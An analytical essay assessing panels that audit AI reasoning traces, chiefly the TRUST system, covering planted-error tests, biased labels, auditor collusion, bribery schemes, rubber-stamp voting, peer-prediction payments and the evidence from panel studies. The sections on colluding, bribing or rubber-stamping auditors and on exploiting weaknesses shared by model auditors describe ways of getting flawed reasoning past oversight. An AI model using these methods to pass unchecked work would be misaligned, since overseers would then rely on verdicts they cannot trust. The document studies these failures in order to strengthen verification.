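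The same test shows the value of combining auditors that work in different ways. A majority vote of language-model judges caught 87% of the planted faults and the rule-based checker caught 71%, but together they caught 97%.

Planted errors also tend to be easier to find than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers of scientific papers, used a language model to insert contradictions into the text. Human raters checked 50 of them and found that 34% did not fit the neighbouring sentences. A reviewer could notice such a passage without understanding the science. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, one judge scored 0.939 on false statements made up for the test and 0.827 on errors selected by physicians.

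The gap was larger in a test of a system that turns questions into database queries and withholds low-confidence answers. According to *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), the system withheld 70% to 90% of the planted errors that language-model judges had to find, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers it produced itself. It also withheld a third to two-fifths of the correct answers used for comparison, so it barely distinguished its real errors from correct answers.

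Testers can reduce this problem by planting errors of graded difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) did so in scientific papers, and almost every reviewing system caught more errors as they became more blatant. The best systems still caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest ones. Results broken down by difficulty at least show how quickly detection falls as errors become harder to see. Omissions need their own category. In the study of clinical notes, the best settings caught only 25% to 37% of the planted omissions. The skipped age rule in the stroke example is also an omission.

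### Reference labels that share the auditors' bias

Someone who plants an error in a segment knows what is wrong with it. But to measure how often a panel misses real errors, someone must first label the flawed segments, and those labels can be wrong.

Random mistakes in the labels make auditors appear to share more errors than they do. This may have happened with Kohli's panel, and Afrin and Shihab prove that noise in a reference score has the same effect for judges that give numerical scores. The result also depends on how answers are graded. In Chen's test without answer options, five language models graded each answer against the reference. All 18 models tested failed on 10 of the 79 questions when a majority of graders decided, on 19 when every grader had to accept an answer, and on three when one acceptance was enough.

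Labels from someone who shares the auditors' bias are more dangerous because they make the false-pass rate look lower than it is. Suppose a false belief makes a panel pass 5% of flawed segments, and the labeler, who holds the same belief, marks four-fifths of the passed ones as sound. The measured false-pass rate will be about 1%. Collecting more labels from the same person will make that estimate look more precise without correcting it.

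When models agree with one another but not with human raters, it can be hard to tell whose bias is at fault. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies classify why pupils had gone wrong in 100 extracts from maths tutoring sessions. The models agreed with one another much better (kappa 0.76 to 0.78) than with the labels two human raters had agreed on (0.52 to 0.60). The models diagnosed conceptual misunderstandings too often. This is good evidence that models from different companies share a way of reading the dialogue that these raters did not. But the raters' initial agreement was only 0.59, and they had to discuss 29 of the 100 cases, so some of the difference may reflect how those two people resolved the doubtful cases.

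Afrin and Shihab show that comparing the judges with a second set of labels as well as the first cancels the random noise, provided the errors in the two sets are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. This condition is hard to meet. When they compared two reference models from different families, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school maths but −0.21 on open-ended questions, so at least one model was a poor guide to quality there.

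The method also fails if the reference sets share the judges' bias. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows that if an operator trusts one biased set and uses it to check a second, the second can appear entirely unbiased. Sunkavalli proposes a formula that estimates the bias in each set instead of assuming that one is sound. It requires at least two judges and two reference sets, and assumes that a single common factor accounts for all the errors the judges share. Sunkavalli tested that assumption on a panel of human raters and a panel of language models from six providers, and it failed for both. The formula has worked in simulations but has not yet produced a valid estimate for a real panel.

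The safest reference labels are produced differently from the auditors' verdicts, such as by exact calculation or formal proof. Where neither is possible, the labels have to come from people, who may have learned from the same textbooks as the models and share their errors.

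## Auditors who collude or vote for the reward

An auditor who can recognise a flawed segment may still have a reason to pass it. Several auditors may agree on their votes beforehand, one party may hold several seats under different names, or an auditor may save effort by voting without reading. TRUST seals votes so that auditors can't copy them, but none of these tactics requires seeing another auditor's vote.

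TRUST uses stakes, credential checks, random draws and payments to discourage auditors from colluding or voting for the reward. The writer of a trace may also exploit a weakness that all model auditors share, without corrupting any of them. Fines would not help then, because every auditor would be voting in good faith.

### What stakes, credentials and random draws add

A stake gives an auditor something to lose, and because TRUST weights the draw for panel seats by stake, an owner gains no seats by opening extra accounts. An owner with 20% of the stake would still hold at least two seats on 26% of five-seat panels, enough to block a sound segment, and four or five seats on 0.7% of panels, enough to certify a flawed one.

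The cap on stakes that Huang and colleagues propose needs an identity check, because otherwise an owner could avoid it by opening another account. TRUST verifies the credentials of human auditors but requires only a stake from the operators of programs and language models.

Credentials can confirm that an auditor is a licensed physician, but not whether five physicians work for the same company or have agreed how to vote. The random draw is the main obstacle for a colluding group, and it is weaker in narrow fields. If only 12 people are qualified to judge a segment and four of them collude, a five-seat panel will include all four about 1% of the time and at least two about 58% of the time.

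Huang and colleagues also count sealed votes as a defence against attackers who adapt their tactics. But when TRUST opens the votes, colluding auditors can check whether each of them voted as agreed.

### Rewards, penalties and reputation

In the published example, an auditor who votes with the consensus earns 6 units. One who votes against it loses 8 units with some probability and otherwise gets nothing. That probability depends on the auditor's reputation, r, a number from 0 to 1:

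penalty probability = p_min + (p_max − p_min)(1 − r)

After each segment, the system multiplies each auditor's reputation by 0.9, then adds 0.1 if the auditor voted with the consensus. Reputation therefore settles near the share of the auditor's recent votes that matched the consensus.

With the highest penalty probability, 0.5, a vote against the consensus costs 4 units on average. An auditor who matches the consensus a fraction a of the time then earns

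6a − 4(1 − a) = 10a − 4

units per segment. An honest person who is right 70% of the time earns 3.0 if the consensus is always right. The 2026 paper attributes this figure to an auditor with a high reputation, but a penalty probability of 0.5 applies to one with a reputation of zero.

An auditor needs to match the consensus only 40% of the time to break even, so tossing a coin would earn an average of 1.0 per segment. But Huang and colleagues (2025) report that random guessers lost money in their simulation, so it must have used different settings or a different rule.

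Under the economic half of TRUST's main theorem, honest auditors almost certainly profit and malicious ones almost certainly lose. In the example, an honest auditor's chance of ending a day without a profit is below 1 in 10⁸⁰. That figure assumes the auditor checks 1,440 segments in 24 hours, or one a minute without a break, which no person could do. The conclusion does not depend on that workload, since the chance is still only about 0.8% with 20 segments a day.

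The theorem also requires a minimum penalty probability, p_min, of at least 0.33 in this example. The 2025 paper sets it at 0.2, which is too low. The 2026 version corrects this to 0.35, although an earlier passage still gives 0.2. The mistake is harmless because the condition is stricter than it needs to be. Under the theorem, a malicious auditor loses at least 1.6 units per segment on average, and an auditor who always votes against the consensus already loses that much when p_min is 0.2, since 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.

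Reputation adds little to the deterrent. With the corrected settings, the average fine for voting against the consensus rises only from 2.8 units for an auditor with a perfect record to 4.0 for one with the worst. If an auditor with a perfect record is outvoted after one dishonest vote, its reputation drops to 0.9, then recovers half of that loss within seven votes. Huang and colleagues expect the reputation system to discourage attackers who choose when to vote dishonestly, but effects this small would hardly deter them.

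### When a coalition sets the consensus

TRUST has no ground truth for whether a segment is sound, so it counts a vote as correct if it matches the consensus. Its profit guarantee therefore assumes that the consensus is right.

If four colluding auditors on a panel of five pass a flawed segment and the fifth votes to fail it, the contract pays each colluder 6 units and raises their reputations, for example from 0.70 to 0.73. The honest auditor loses up to 4 units on average, and their reputation drops from 0.70 to 0.63. An auditor who keeps reporting such errors therefore has a financial reason to join the coalition or leave.

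TRUST lets model providers challenge a verdict, but a provider has an incentive to challenge false rejections of its own traces and not false passes.

Two colluders among five auditors may be enough to make the contract reward them instead of the honest majority. With a quorum of four, their two "fail" votes block a sound segment that the other three pass. Huang and colleagues' definition does not specify whether "consensus" means the recorded verdict or the majority's view. If it means the recorded verdict, the contract pays the two colluders and may fine the three honest auditors. If it means the majority's view, the contract pays the honest auditors for a verdict that the system then overrules.

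### Voting without reading

If 80% of segments are sound and the consensus is right, an auditor who approves everything matches it 80% of the time. This auditor earns an average of 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 = 4.0 units per segment, a third more than the honest person who reads every segment and is right 70% of the time.

In their 2025 paper, Huang and colleagues expect such "rubber-stamp" auditing to work only until the auditors' reputations collapse. But under the published rule, an auditor who approves everything settles at a reputation of about 0.8, above an honest person's 0.7. Replacing one of five honest people on a panel with a rubber-stamper raises the rate of false passes from 3.1% to 8.4%, and replacing two raises it to 21.6%.

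These payoffs change when the consensus can be wrong. The next table shows the average payoff for one auditor on a panel of five humans. The other four auditors are honest, and each is right 70% of the time. The penalty probability is 0.5, and 80% of segments are sound.

| Strategy | Consensus always right | Consensus is the recorded verdict (four passes needed) | Consensus is the majority view |
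|---|---|---|---|
| Judges honestly, right 70% of the time | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Approves everything | 4.0 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Rejects everything | −2.0 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Tosses a coin | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Always votes wrongly | −4.0 | 2.2 | −0.5 |

If the recorded verdict counts as the consensus, an auditor earns the most by rejecting everything. With one certain "fail" vote, a segment passes only if all four other auditors approve it, which they do for only 24% of sound segments. Even an auditor who votes wrongly every time makes a profit, although the theorem predicts a loss of 4.0. Under all three definitions of consensus, some way of voting without reading earns more than honest work, even before counting the effort of reading.

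More accurate panels would bring the results closer to the first column, where an auditor who was right 95% of the time would earn 5.5. The incentive to skip the work is therefore strongest on the hard segments that TRUST sends to people.

### Paying for planted errors

The contract can use planted errors to score auditors' votes because the correct vote is already known. Huang and colleagues suggest planting three kinds: obvious errors, such as arithmetic contradictions; subtle ones, such as a flipped sign; and ones only a specialist would notice, such as a drug the patient must not take. They also suggest monitoring approval rates. An honest auditor should approve fewer segments as the material gets harder, while a rubber-stamper's approval rate stays high.

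An auditor who approves everything misses every planted error and loses 4 units on average each time. If a fraction h of all segments contain planted errors, this auditor earns 4.0 − 8h per segment. An honest auditor still earns 3.0, assuming that planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones, so honest work pays better only if h is above 12.5%. If reading a segment takes effort worth 1 unit, h has to exceed 25%.

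Planting errors in one segment out of eight would be expensive, so the operator could plant fewer and impose larger fines for missing them. If 2% of segments had planted errors, the average fine for missing one would have to be about 64 units, 16 times the present level. Honest auditors would also be fined for the ones they missed, which would lower their earnings from 3.0 to about 2.6 units per segment.

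Honest voting is harder to restore once every auditor has stopped reading. If the other four auditors approve everything, a fifth who does the same earns 6 units on every ordinary segment, while one who judges honestly earns 2.2. With the current fines, honest work would earn more only if planted errors made up more than 35% of segments.

Planted errors also do little to catch a coalition that cheats selectively. If its members vote honestly on everything except one client's traces, they will do well on the test unless the operator plants errors in those traces.

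### Paying for honest reports without a known truth

Economists have studied how to reward honest reports that nobody can check. Paying auditors to match each other's votes may fail even if nobody colludes. Suppose two auditors judge the same segment, each is right 70% of the time, and 80% of segments are sound. An auditor who sees an error should still expect the other to pass the segment with probability 0.55, because most segments are sound and the apparent error may be the auditor's own mistake. An auditor paid for matching therefore does better by voting "pass".

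In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a remedy called peer prediction. As *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) explains, their method uses a proper scoring rule to pay each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's. Under such a rule, forecasters expect to earn the most by stating what they believe.

In the example, the operator would treat a "pass" vote as a forecast that the other auditor will pass the segment with probability 0.66, and a "fail" vote as a forecast of 0.55. These are the beliefs an honest auditor would hold after finding no error and after finding one, respectively. A simple rule scores each vote as 1 minus the squared error of its forecast. If the other auditor is honest, an auditor who has found an error expects to score more by voting "fail". Honest voting is therefore an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by changing strategy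 alone.

The advantage is only about 0.012 points in this example, so the operator would have to multiply the payments by about 85 to make an honest "fail" vote worth one unit more than a false "pass".

In *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) name two main limitations of the original method. The operator has to know in advance how likely each combination of reports is, which here means knowing the share of sound segments and the auditors' accuracy. The method also has dishonest equilibria, which often reward auditors more than honesty does. If both auditors in the example always vote "pass", each scores 0.89, compared with an average of 0.77 when both are honest.

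An equilibrium like this, in which everyone gives the same report regardless of what they saw, is called uninformative. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) describes such equilibria as a fundamental challenge when nobody learns the truth, and proves that its own method has one. In TRUST, the uninformative equilibrium is a panel that approves everything.

Paying an auditor based on a peer's report can reward honesty only if that report is related to what the auditor saw. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a study of AI tools for economic theory, describes a tool that tried to design payments for honest grading but scored each grader against a number constructed to be independent of that grader's observation. A grader could do at least as well by always giving the same grade as by grading honestly, and the tool's internal reviewer rejected the scheme. Peers who approve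 everything create the same problem, since their votes are unrelated to what anyone else found.

Later methods reward honest reporting more than uninformative reporting. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) does this for reports with two possible answers, such as pass and fail, by carefully choosing the scoring rule and slightly modifying the peer prediction method. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) uses methods that compare two people's reports across several tasks and pay for the mutual information between them, which measures how much one set of reports reveals about the other.

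A simple version of this idea pays two auditors the rate at which their votes agree on the same segment, minus the rate at which their votes agree on different segments. The two honest auditors in the example agree 58% of the time on the same segment and would agree 53% of the time on different segments, so they earn 0.05 per segment. An auditor who approves everything agrees with an honest one equally often in both cases and earns nothing. Two auditors who approve everything agree 100% of the time in both cases and also earn nothing.

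Some collusion survives these repairs. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, for a large class of methods that do not know the likely pattern of reports, honesty can never earn a strictly higher reward than certain agreements to swap the labels. If all auditors voted "pass" for flawed segments and "fail" for sound ones, their votes would predict one another as well as honest votes do. A few planted errors would easily expose this agreement. A shared shortcut is more worrying. If every auditor rejected long segments and approved short ones, their votes would vary and still match, so the method would reward them well even though they ignored the reasoning.

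*SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets that run on blockchains, reports that no such market uses these methods. The survey attributes this partly to their complexity. The methods are also sensitive to one party posing as many, and can fail when voters rely on the same source of information. An audit could fail in this last way if its auditors are language models with similar training.

### Bribing auditors who want to agree

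*Buying Private Data without Verification* points out that most peer-prediction research up to 2014 also assumed that people do not care what the operator does with their reports. An audit gives outsiders a reason to make auditors care about the result, because a certificate may be worth far more to a provider than the auditors' fees.

Rewards for agreement can make bribery very cheap. Suppose a provider wants a panel to pass a flawed segment and promises 11 units to any auditor who votes "pass" if the segment fails anyway. The provider promises nothing if the segment passes. With TRUST's payments and a penalty probability of 0.5, an auditor then expects the following:

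| Auditor's vote | If the segment fails | If the segment passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 6 | −4 |
| Pass | −4 + 11 = 7 | 6 |

Voting "pass" pays more in both cases. If the auditors believe the promise and care only about the money, they all vote "pass", the segment passes, and the provider owes nothing. Blockchain developers call this the P + epsilon attack, because the promised payment only has to be slightly more than what the voter would otherwise lose. Here that loss is 10 units, so a reserve of 55 units is enough to promise each of the five auditors 11.

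The auditors must trust the provider to pay the bribe, unless a smart contract holds the money and releases it automatically. Sealing the votes doesn't prevent this, because TRUST opens them afterwards and anyone can see who earned the bribe. Keeping individual votes secret permanently would make the deal harder to enforce, but the public could not check the count or the fines.

Real auditors may refuse a bribe because they are honest or because they value their future income. Larger stakes and fines would make bribes more expensive, and a secret panel would be harder to approach. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes nobody corrupts auditors during a session.

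### Staked votes on disputed facts

Polymarket, where people bet on real events, has used a similar voting system with large sums at stake. It uses a protocol called UMA to determine what happened. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, and UMA accepts the proposal if nobody disputes it in time. About 1.5% of proposals are disputed. When that happens, holders of UMA's token cast sealed votes, and those who vote for the losing answer forfeit some of their stake. Unlike TRUST, which draws a panel, UMA lets all token holders vote.

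*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a dispute over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would appear in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. Traders exchanged more than $200 million on the question. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders considered this a suit, but others disagreed because he wore no tie and the pieces did not match. Users proposed and disputed both answers, and UMA's token holders settled on "no". Traders who had bet on "yes" complained that concentrated voting power and subjective judgement had made the process unfair. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied any manipulation.

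The case does not prove collusion, because reasonable people can disagree about what counts as a suit. But the payment rule gave each voter a reason to predict the result rather than answer the question. Someone who sincerely thought it was a suit, but expected the largest holders to vote "no", would have lost money by voting "yes". *SoK* reports that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and that 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to decide a result. In TRUST, a group with 45.6% of the stake that voted together would hold a quorum on about 14% of five-seat panels.

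*SoK* also explains why such votes often work. When the truth is obvious, each voter expects the others to report it, so even voters who care only about money do the same. *SoK* warns that this can fail if large holders visibly back a wrong answer early, and cites a Polymarket dispute over whether Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States.

Some evidence suggests that most of UMA's decisions followed from the rules and the public evidence. Wen and colleagues gave language models the rules for 259 disputed questions and let them search for information published before each vote ended. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, reached the same result as the token holders in 232 cases (89.6%). Wen and colleagues counted UMA's result as the correct answer, so their study cannot show whether the model or the token holders were right in the other 27. TRUST's definition of a correct vote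 has the same limitation.

*Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reports a similar dispute in 2026, in which traders disagreed over whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran met the contract's requirement of a "permanent" end to hostilities. The decision fell to token holders, nine of whom controlled half the voting power. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports that a lawsuit the following month alleged that Polymarket's process for settling outcomes is open to manipulation.

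*SoK* favours secret ballots, panels drawn from a subset of voters, possibly chosen by expertise, and larger panels on appeal, with higher fees for those who appeal. TRUST already uses sealed votes and random panels. Larger panels on appeal would force a briber to win over more people, but TRUST would also have to lower its 66% vote threshold for human auditors, because at that threshold a large human panel rejects most sound segments even without a bribe.

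## What auditor panels have gained over a single auditor in tests

Huang and colleagues tested TRUST on annotated reasoning traces, on traces written by two of its own auditors, and with human auditors. TRUST scored higher than the other panels each time, but on the traces written by its own auditors, a single model did far better than any panel.

### Two hundred annotated traces

In a 2025 paper, Huang and colleagues took 200 traces from a public collection on subjects such as engineering, physics and biology. Each reasoning step and final answer in the collection has a correctness label. Six small language models audited the traces, alone and as panels under several voting rules. TRUST audited the same traces after splitting them into graphs. The researchers also simulated corrupt auditors by flipping some of the votes.

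| Method | Accuracy, no votes flipped | Accuracy, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| TRUST | 72.4% | 63.4% |
| Majority vote | 68.7% | 61.4% |
| Supermajority vote | 68.7% | 61.2% |
| Weighted vote | 68.1% | 60.9% |
| Unanimous vote | 45.6% | 47.4% |
| Best single model | 67.7% | 60.5% |
| Weakest single model | 52.1% | 51.3% |

Majority voting gained one percentage point over the best single model, and TRUST gained another 3.7. Those 3.7 points may not come from voting at all, because TRUST also splits the traces differently.

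A lead of 3.7 points is about seven traces out of 200. It would be statistically significant only if TRUST and the majority vote had disagreed on no more than about 14 traces, and Huang and colleagues do not report how often the two methods disagreed. With one verdict for each of 200 traces, the scores would be multiples of 0.5%, but they are not. If the scores count segments instead, the sample is larger, but segments of the same trace are not independent.

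Huang and colleagues (2026) write that TRUST raises the reliability of open-source models from 45% to 72.4%. However, every individual model in the 2025 table scored at least 52.1%. The only result near 45% came from the panel that had to be unanimous, which poorly represents ordinary practice.

### The missing gain

The five best single models were right 66.0% of the time on average. If such auditors erred independently, and equally often on sound and flawed traces, a majority of five would be right about 78% of the time. The actual majority was right 68.7% of the time, so the gain from voting was less than a quarter of the expected gain. The expected figure comes from putting Huang and colleagues' scores into the binomial formula, a comparison they do not make themselves. Their text lists a slightly different group of five, which includes the weakest model. For that group, the formula gives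 74.4%, and the gain from voting was just under half of the expected gain.

Correlated errors are the obvious explanation, but there are others. If the auditors approved most flawed traces, as Claude Opus 4.8 did with flawed proofs, a majority vote could lower their accuracy even if their errors were independent. Wrong labels in the collection would also lower every score. If the experiment used TRUST's share rule to turn segment verdicts into trace verdicts, a trace with one flawed step could pass even when the panel caught the flaw.

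### Random flips are not coordinated attacks

Huang and colleagues flipped between 5% and 20% of the votes. In their table, TRUST's lead over majority voting shrinks from 3.7 points to 2.0 as the corruption rate rises, although they write that its advantage grows.

The TRUST paper also describes its system as more resilient to coordinated attacks. Flipping a fixed share of votes does not test this, because colluding auditors can cast wrong votes only on the few traces they care about.

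It is not even clear that the experiment tested voting. If someone flips 20% of a method's final verdicts, an accuracy of 72.4% becomes

0.2 + 0.6 × 0.724 = 63.4%

which is exactly TRUST's score. The same formula predicts the other scores in the table's last column to within about 0.3 points. Flipping votes before the count should usually do less harm, because a panel that agrees can absorb a few bad votes. A five-to-nil verdict, for example, survives random flips of 20% of the votes 94% of the time. The simulation may therefore have flipped verdicts after the panels had decided, when voting could no longer correct anything.

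The test also stops at 20% malicious auditors, although TRUST is supposed to tolerate 30%. At 30%, the same formula would give TRUST 59.0% and majority voting 57.5%.

### Do panels remove favouritism?

In the second experiment, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and GPT-OSS-20B answered questions in several subjects, and the six models audited their traces. The paper reports 200 questions in one place and 300 in another. GPT-OSS-20B, auditing alone, was right 60.9% of the time, compared with 34.1% for TRUST, 30.5% for the best of the other panels, and 28.1% for the average single model.

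These scores are strangely low. If the auditors voted pass or fail, random guessing would have scored about 50%, beating everything except GPT-OSS-20B. DeepSeek-R1-8B was right only 15.2% of the time, so something systematic must have gone wrong. It may have rejected nearly everything, or the scoring program may have misread its verdicts. Without an explanation, TRUST's lead over the other panels in this test is weak evidence that it audits better.

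Huang and colleagues measured bias as the rate at which a model approved its own traces minus the rate at which it approved the other model's. Bias was +44.4 points for GPT-OSS-20B and −11.3 for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B. Some of this difference may reflect trace quality, because GPT-OSS-20B is more than ten times the size of the other model and probably wrote better traces, which a fair auditor would approve more often. To separate favouritism from quality, the test would need to compare approval rates for traces of equal quality.

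The paper gives the average bias of single auditors as +5.5. It divides the sum of two auditors' scores by six, counting four auditors that wrote no traces and have no bias score. The average of the two actual scores is +16.6.

Huang and colleagues conclude that TRUST is free of bias, but their table shows a dash instead of a bias score for it. A panel has no traces of its own, so the measure does not apply. They could have tested whether TRUST's panels favoured traces from one of the two models, but they report no such test.

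### Fifteen students and ten problems

TRUST's best result came from an experiment in which 15 doctoral students checked solutions to ten school maths problems. A TRUST panel of people, language models and programs had an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for people alone. When Huang and colleagues replaced the graph with random or fixed-length pieces of text, the F1 score fell to 0.40.

Two models wrote the solutions, so there were probably no more than 20 traces. In a sample that small, an auditor who finds eight of ten flawed traces and raises no false alarms has an F1 score of 0.89. One who finds seven and raises one false alarm scores 0.78. Two verdicts could therefore account for the gap between TRUST and people alone. Using 15 students does not solve this, because more auditors cannot make up for so few problems.

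The drop to 0.40 is larger and so harder to dismiss, but the splitting may not have caused it. Huang and colleagues note that all three alternatives used GPT-OSS-20B. Cutting a text every two sentences does not require a language model, so GPT-OSS-20B was probably the auditor. If so, the alternatives lacked both the human auditors and the graph, and the test cannot separate the two effects.

TRUST also had a much better Brier score, 0.074 compared with 0.34 for people alone. Much of that improvement could come from averaging votes. If 15 people each give yes-or-no verdicts and are independently wrong 34% of the time, their individual Brier score is 0.34. Treating the share of votes as a probability gives the panel a score of about 0.13, even though each person is no more accurate than before.

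The study is evidence that a mixed panel can audit easy maths, but it cannot show how large the panel's advantage is or whether it extends to medicine or law. The 2026 paper repeats the scores but mentions 30 participants instead of 15.

That paper also reports that TRUST cut the rate of harmful actions by AI agents from 8.2% to 0.4%. The comparison was with agents that TRUST did not supervise, so a single auditor might have achieved much the same reduction.

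### Choosing answers by agreement

The strongest evidence for panels comes from *LLMs as a Jury*, where Liu used agreement between separately trained models to choose among possible answers. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. Three other models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, each solved the problem without seeing those solutions. Liu then chose the solution whose answer matched those of the most models, using the 12 solutions to break ties.

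Liu compared this with taking the most common of the 12 answers, with asking Qwen3-235B to rate its own solutions, and with four models trained to judge reasoning. Three of those models score individual steps, and the fourth, AceMath-72B, gives a whole solution one score.

| How the answer was chosen | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between models | 96.6% | 56.7% | 35.9% |
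| Most common of the 12 answers | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-235B rates its own solutions | 93.2% | 30.0% | 26.3% |
| Best trained step-scorer | 94.6% | 50.0% | 32.3% |
| AceMath-72B | 95.6% | 56.7% | 30.3% |
| Best possible choice | 98.6% | 56.7% | 53.0% |

On MATH-500, the jury was significantly better than all three step-scorers, but its lead over AceMath-72B could be due to chance. On AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems, it chose a right answer every time the 12 solutions contained one. Across all seven problem sets, covering maths, science and general knowledge, it did at least as well as every alternative Liu tested.

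On AIME 2024, taking more samples from one model did not match a panel of four models. The most common of 32 answers from Qwen3-235B was right 43.3% of the time, while the most common answer from the four models, answering directly with one attempt each, was right 70.0% of the time.

Liu calls the method free because it needs no training or labelled data. But the trained judges had between 7 and 72 billion parameters, while the jury consisted of much larger models that could solve many of the problems themselves. The results show that asking several strong models is better than asking a small trained judge, but not that voting is better than a trained judge of the same strength.

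The GPQA scores need caution too. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so most of these methods barely beat chance. Liu examined the six GPQA questions on which all four models apparently gave the same wrong answer and found that two of the answers were right but in a form the grading program did not recognise. In another case, all four gave an energy per mole where the reference answer was per gram.

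The jury's main limitation for auditing is that it never reads the reasoning. It would pass both stroke-score traces from the clinical example, because both end in a score of 2. Only one method in the table resembles an ordinary language-model audit. In that method, Qwen3-235B read and rated each solution, and it did worst on all three sets of problems.

### The average member and the best member

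Liu also acknowledges that voting does not beat the strongest member of a panel when its members differ widely in strength. This helps explain why results from studies of panels seem to conflict. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* compares the votes of five-member panels with both their average and best members. The panel's most common answer was right 78.1% of the time, which was 12.6 points above the average member (65.5%) and 6.6 points below the best (84.7%).

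That comparison is fair to the panel because the researchers picked the best member using half of the questions and scored it on the other half. Many studies pick the best model after seeing all the results, which slightly inflates its score.

Most of the other evidence shows the same pattern. *BioEVAL* (2026) tested 21 models on 359 multiple-choice questions in bioengineering, and a vote of the seven best models got about four more questions right than the best model alone. In a test of computer programs, Liu's panel did slightly worse than its best member.

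| Task | Panel | Best member |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, 12 models (*From Small to Large*) | 88.0% | 88.3% |
| Colombian law, 15 models (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*) | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Bioengineering, seven models (*BioEVAL*) | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| Programming, four models (Liu) | 90.9% | 93.3% |

Results on judging tasks look similar. Kohli's panel of nine judges beat its best single judge by only 0.2 points on MNLI. Rao and Callison-Burch found that a panel of four beat its most accurate judge by at most 1.0 to 2.3 points, depending on the test settings.

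Panels also cost more. In *From Small to Large*, asking all 12 models cost 10.2 times as much as asking the best one. The best four-model panel reached 89.4% at 3.1 times the cost, but choosing that panel required knowing the results in advance.

An operator with enough labelled examples to identify the best auditor should compare a panel with that auditor. Without any labelled examples, the operator is effectively choosing an auditor at random, so the right comparison is with the panel's average member. A panel then protects well against choosing a bad auditor. TRUST draws its auditors at random, so it benefits from this protection, but an operator who tested the auditors first might need fewer of them.

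### Open answers and pass-or-fail votes

Studies also differ in whether wrong answers can vary, as they do on open questions, or must be the same, as in pass-or-fail votes. If five independent models each have a 40% chance of answering a maths problem correctly, and their wrong answers all differ, the right answer gets the most votes whenever at least two models find it, which happens 66% of the time. If five independent auditors each have the same 40% chance of judging a flawed step correctly, at least three must do so for the majority to be right, which happens only 32% of the time.

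Liu's results show how much the form of the answer may matter. His panel of four was right 43.3% of the time on AIME 2025, where answers are whole numbers, and 45.8% of the time on MMLU-Pro, where models choose from up to ten options. All four gave the same wrong answer on 14.3% of the MMLU-Pro questions, but never on the 30 AIME problems. Liu attributes the difference to the options, which force wrong answers to coincide.

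*RAL2M* (2026), a paper on using language models in service systems, says that the problems of combining models are especially pronounced for yes-or-no judgements, and that several weaker models with correlated errors can outvote a strong one. A panel's success at choosing answers is therefore weak evidence that it can audit reasoning steps.

### Panels that search for errors

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, tested panels on a task much closer to TRUST's. They used 200 solutions to competition maths problems, and people had marked every flawed step in each one. Each juror read the whole solution and listed the errors it found by step number. A moderator, which could not see the problem or the solution, then led a discussion until the jurors settled on a joint list.

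The score is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed steps caught and the share of sound steps left alone, so it is high only when both shares are high.

| Panel | Best member | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Five leading models, including GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | 84.4 |
| The same panel without GPT-5.4 | 73.7 | 81.7 |
| Five large open models | 69.4 | 80.2 |
| Five smaller open models | 65.4 | 80.8 |
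| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b | 69.3 | 82.3 |

Four of the five panels beat their best member by at least eight points, a far larger gain than in the answer-choosing studies. But majority voting on the same lists scored 9 to 26 points lower than discussion. The jurors often missed errors and seldom named the same step, so a majority caught only 38% to 63% of the flawed steps. Combining the lists, so that one objection was enough to reject a step, gave most of the benefit and beat discussion on two of the six panels tested.

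Suppose each of five auditors catches half of the flawed steps, wrongly objects to 10% of the sound ones, and errs independently of the others.

| Objections needed to reject a step | Flawed steps caught | Sound steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 41% |
| 2 | 81% | 8% |
| 3 (majority) | 50% | 0.9% |

For a panel of five, TRUST requires four passes, so two objections are enough to reject a step. With auditors like these, this works much better than a simple majority. Correlated errors would reduce the benefit, and TRUST's auditors see less of the solution than these jurors did.

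The three copies of gpt-oss-120b did about as well as the mixed panels, so most of the gain seems to come from searching the solution several times rather than from combining different kinds of model. The copies scored 82.3, compared with 73.7 for a single check by Claude Opus 4.6. They made almost 11 times as many model calls but cost $12.35 in total, compared with $79.13 for the single check. On a second benchmark, with 1,226 longer and more varied traces, their lead was smaller, at 61.5 to 58.4.

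Adding four models to GPT-5.4, the strongest auditor, raised the score by half a point, well within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 alone, with a simpler prompt from the benchmark's creators, scored 85.3, slightly higher than any of the panels.
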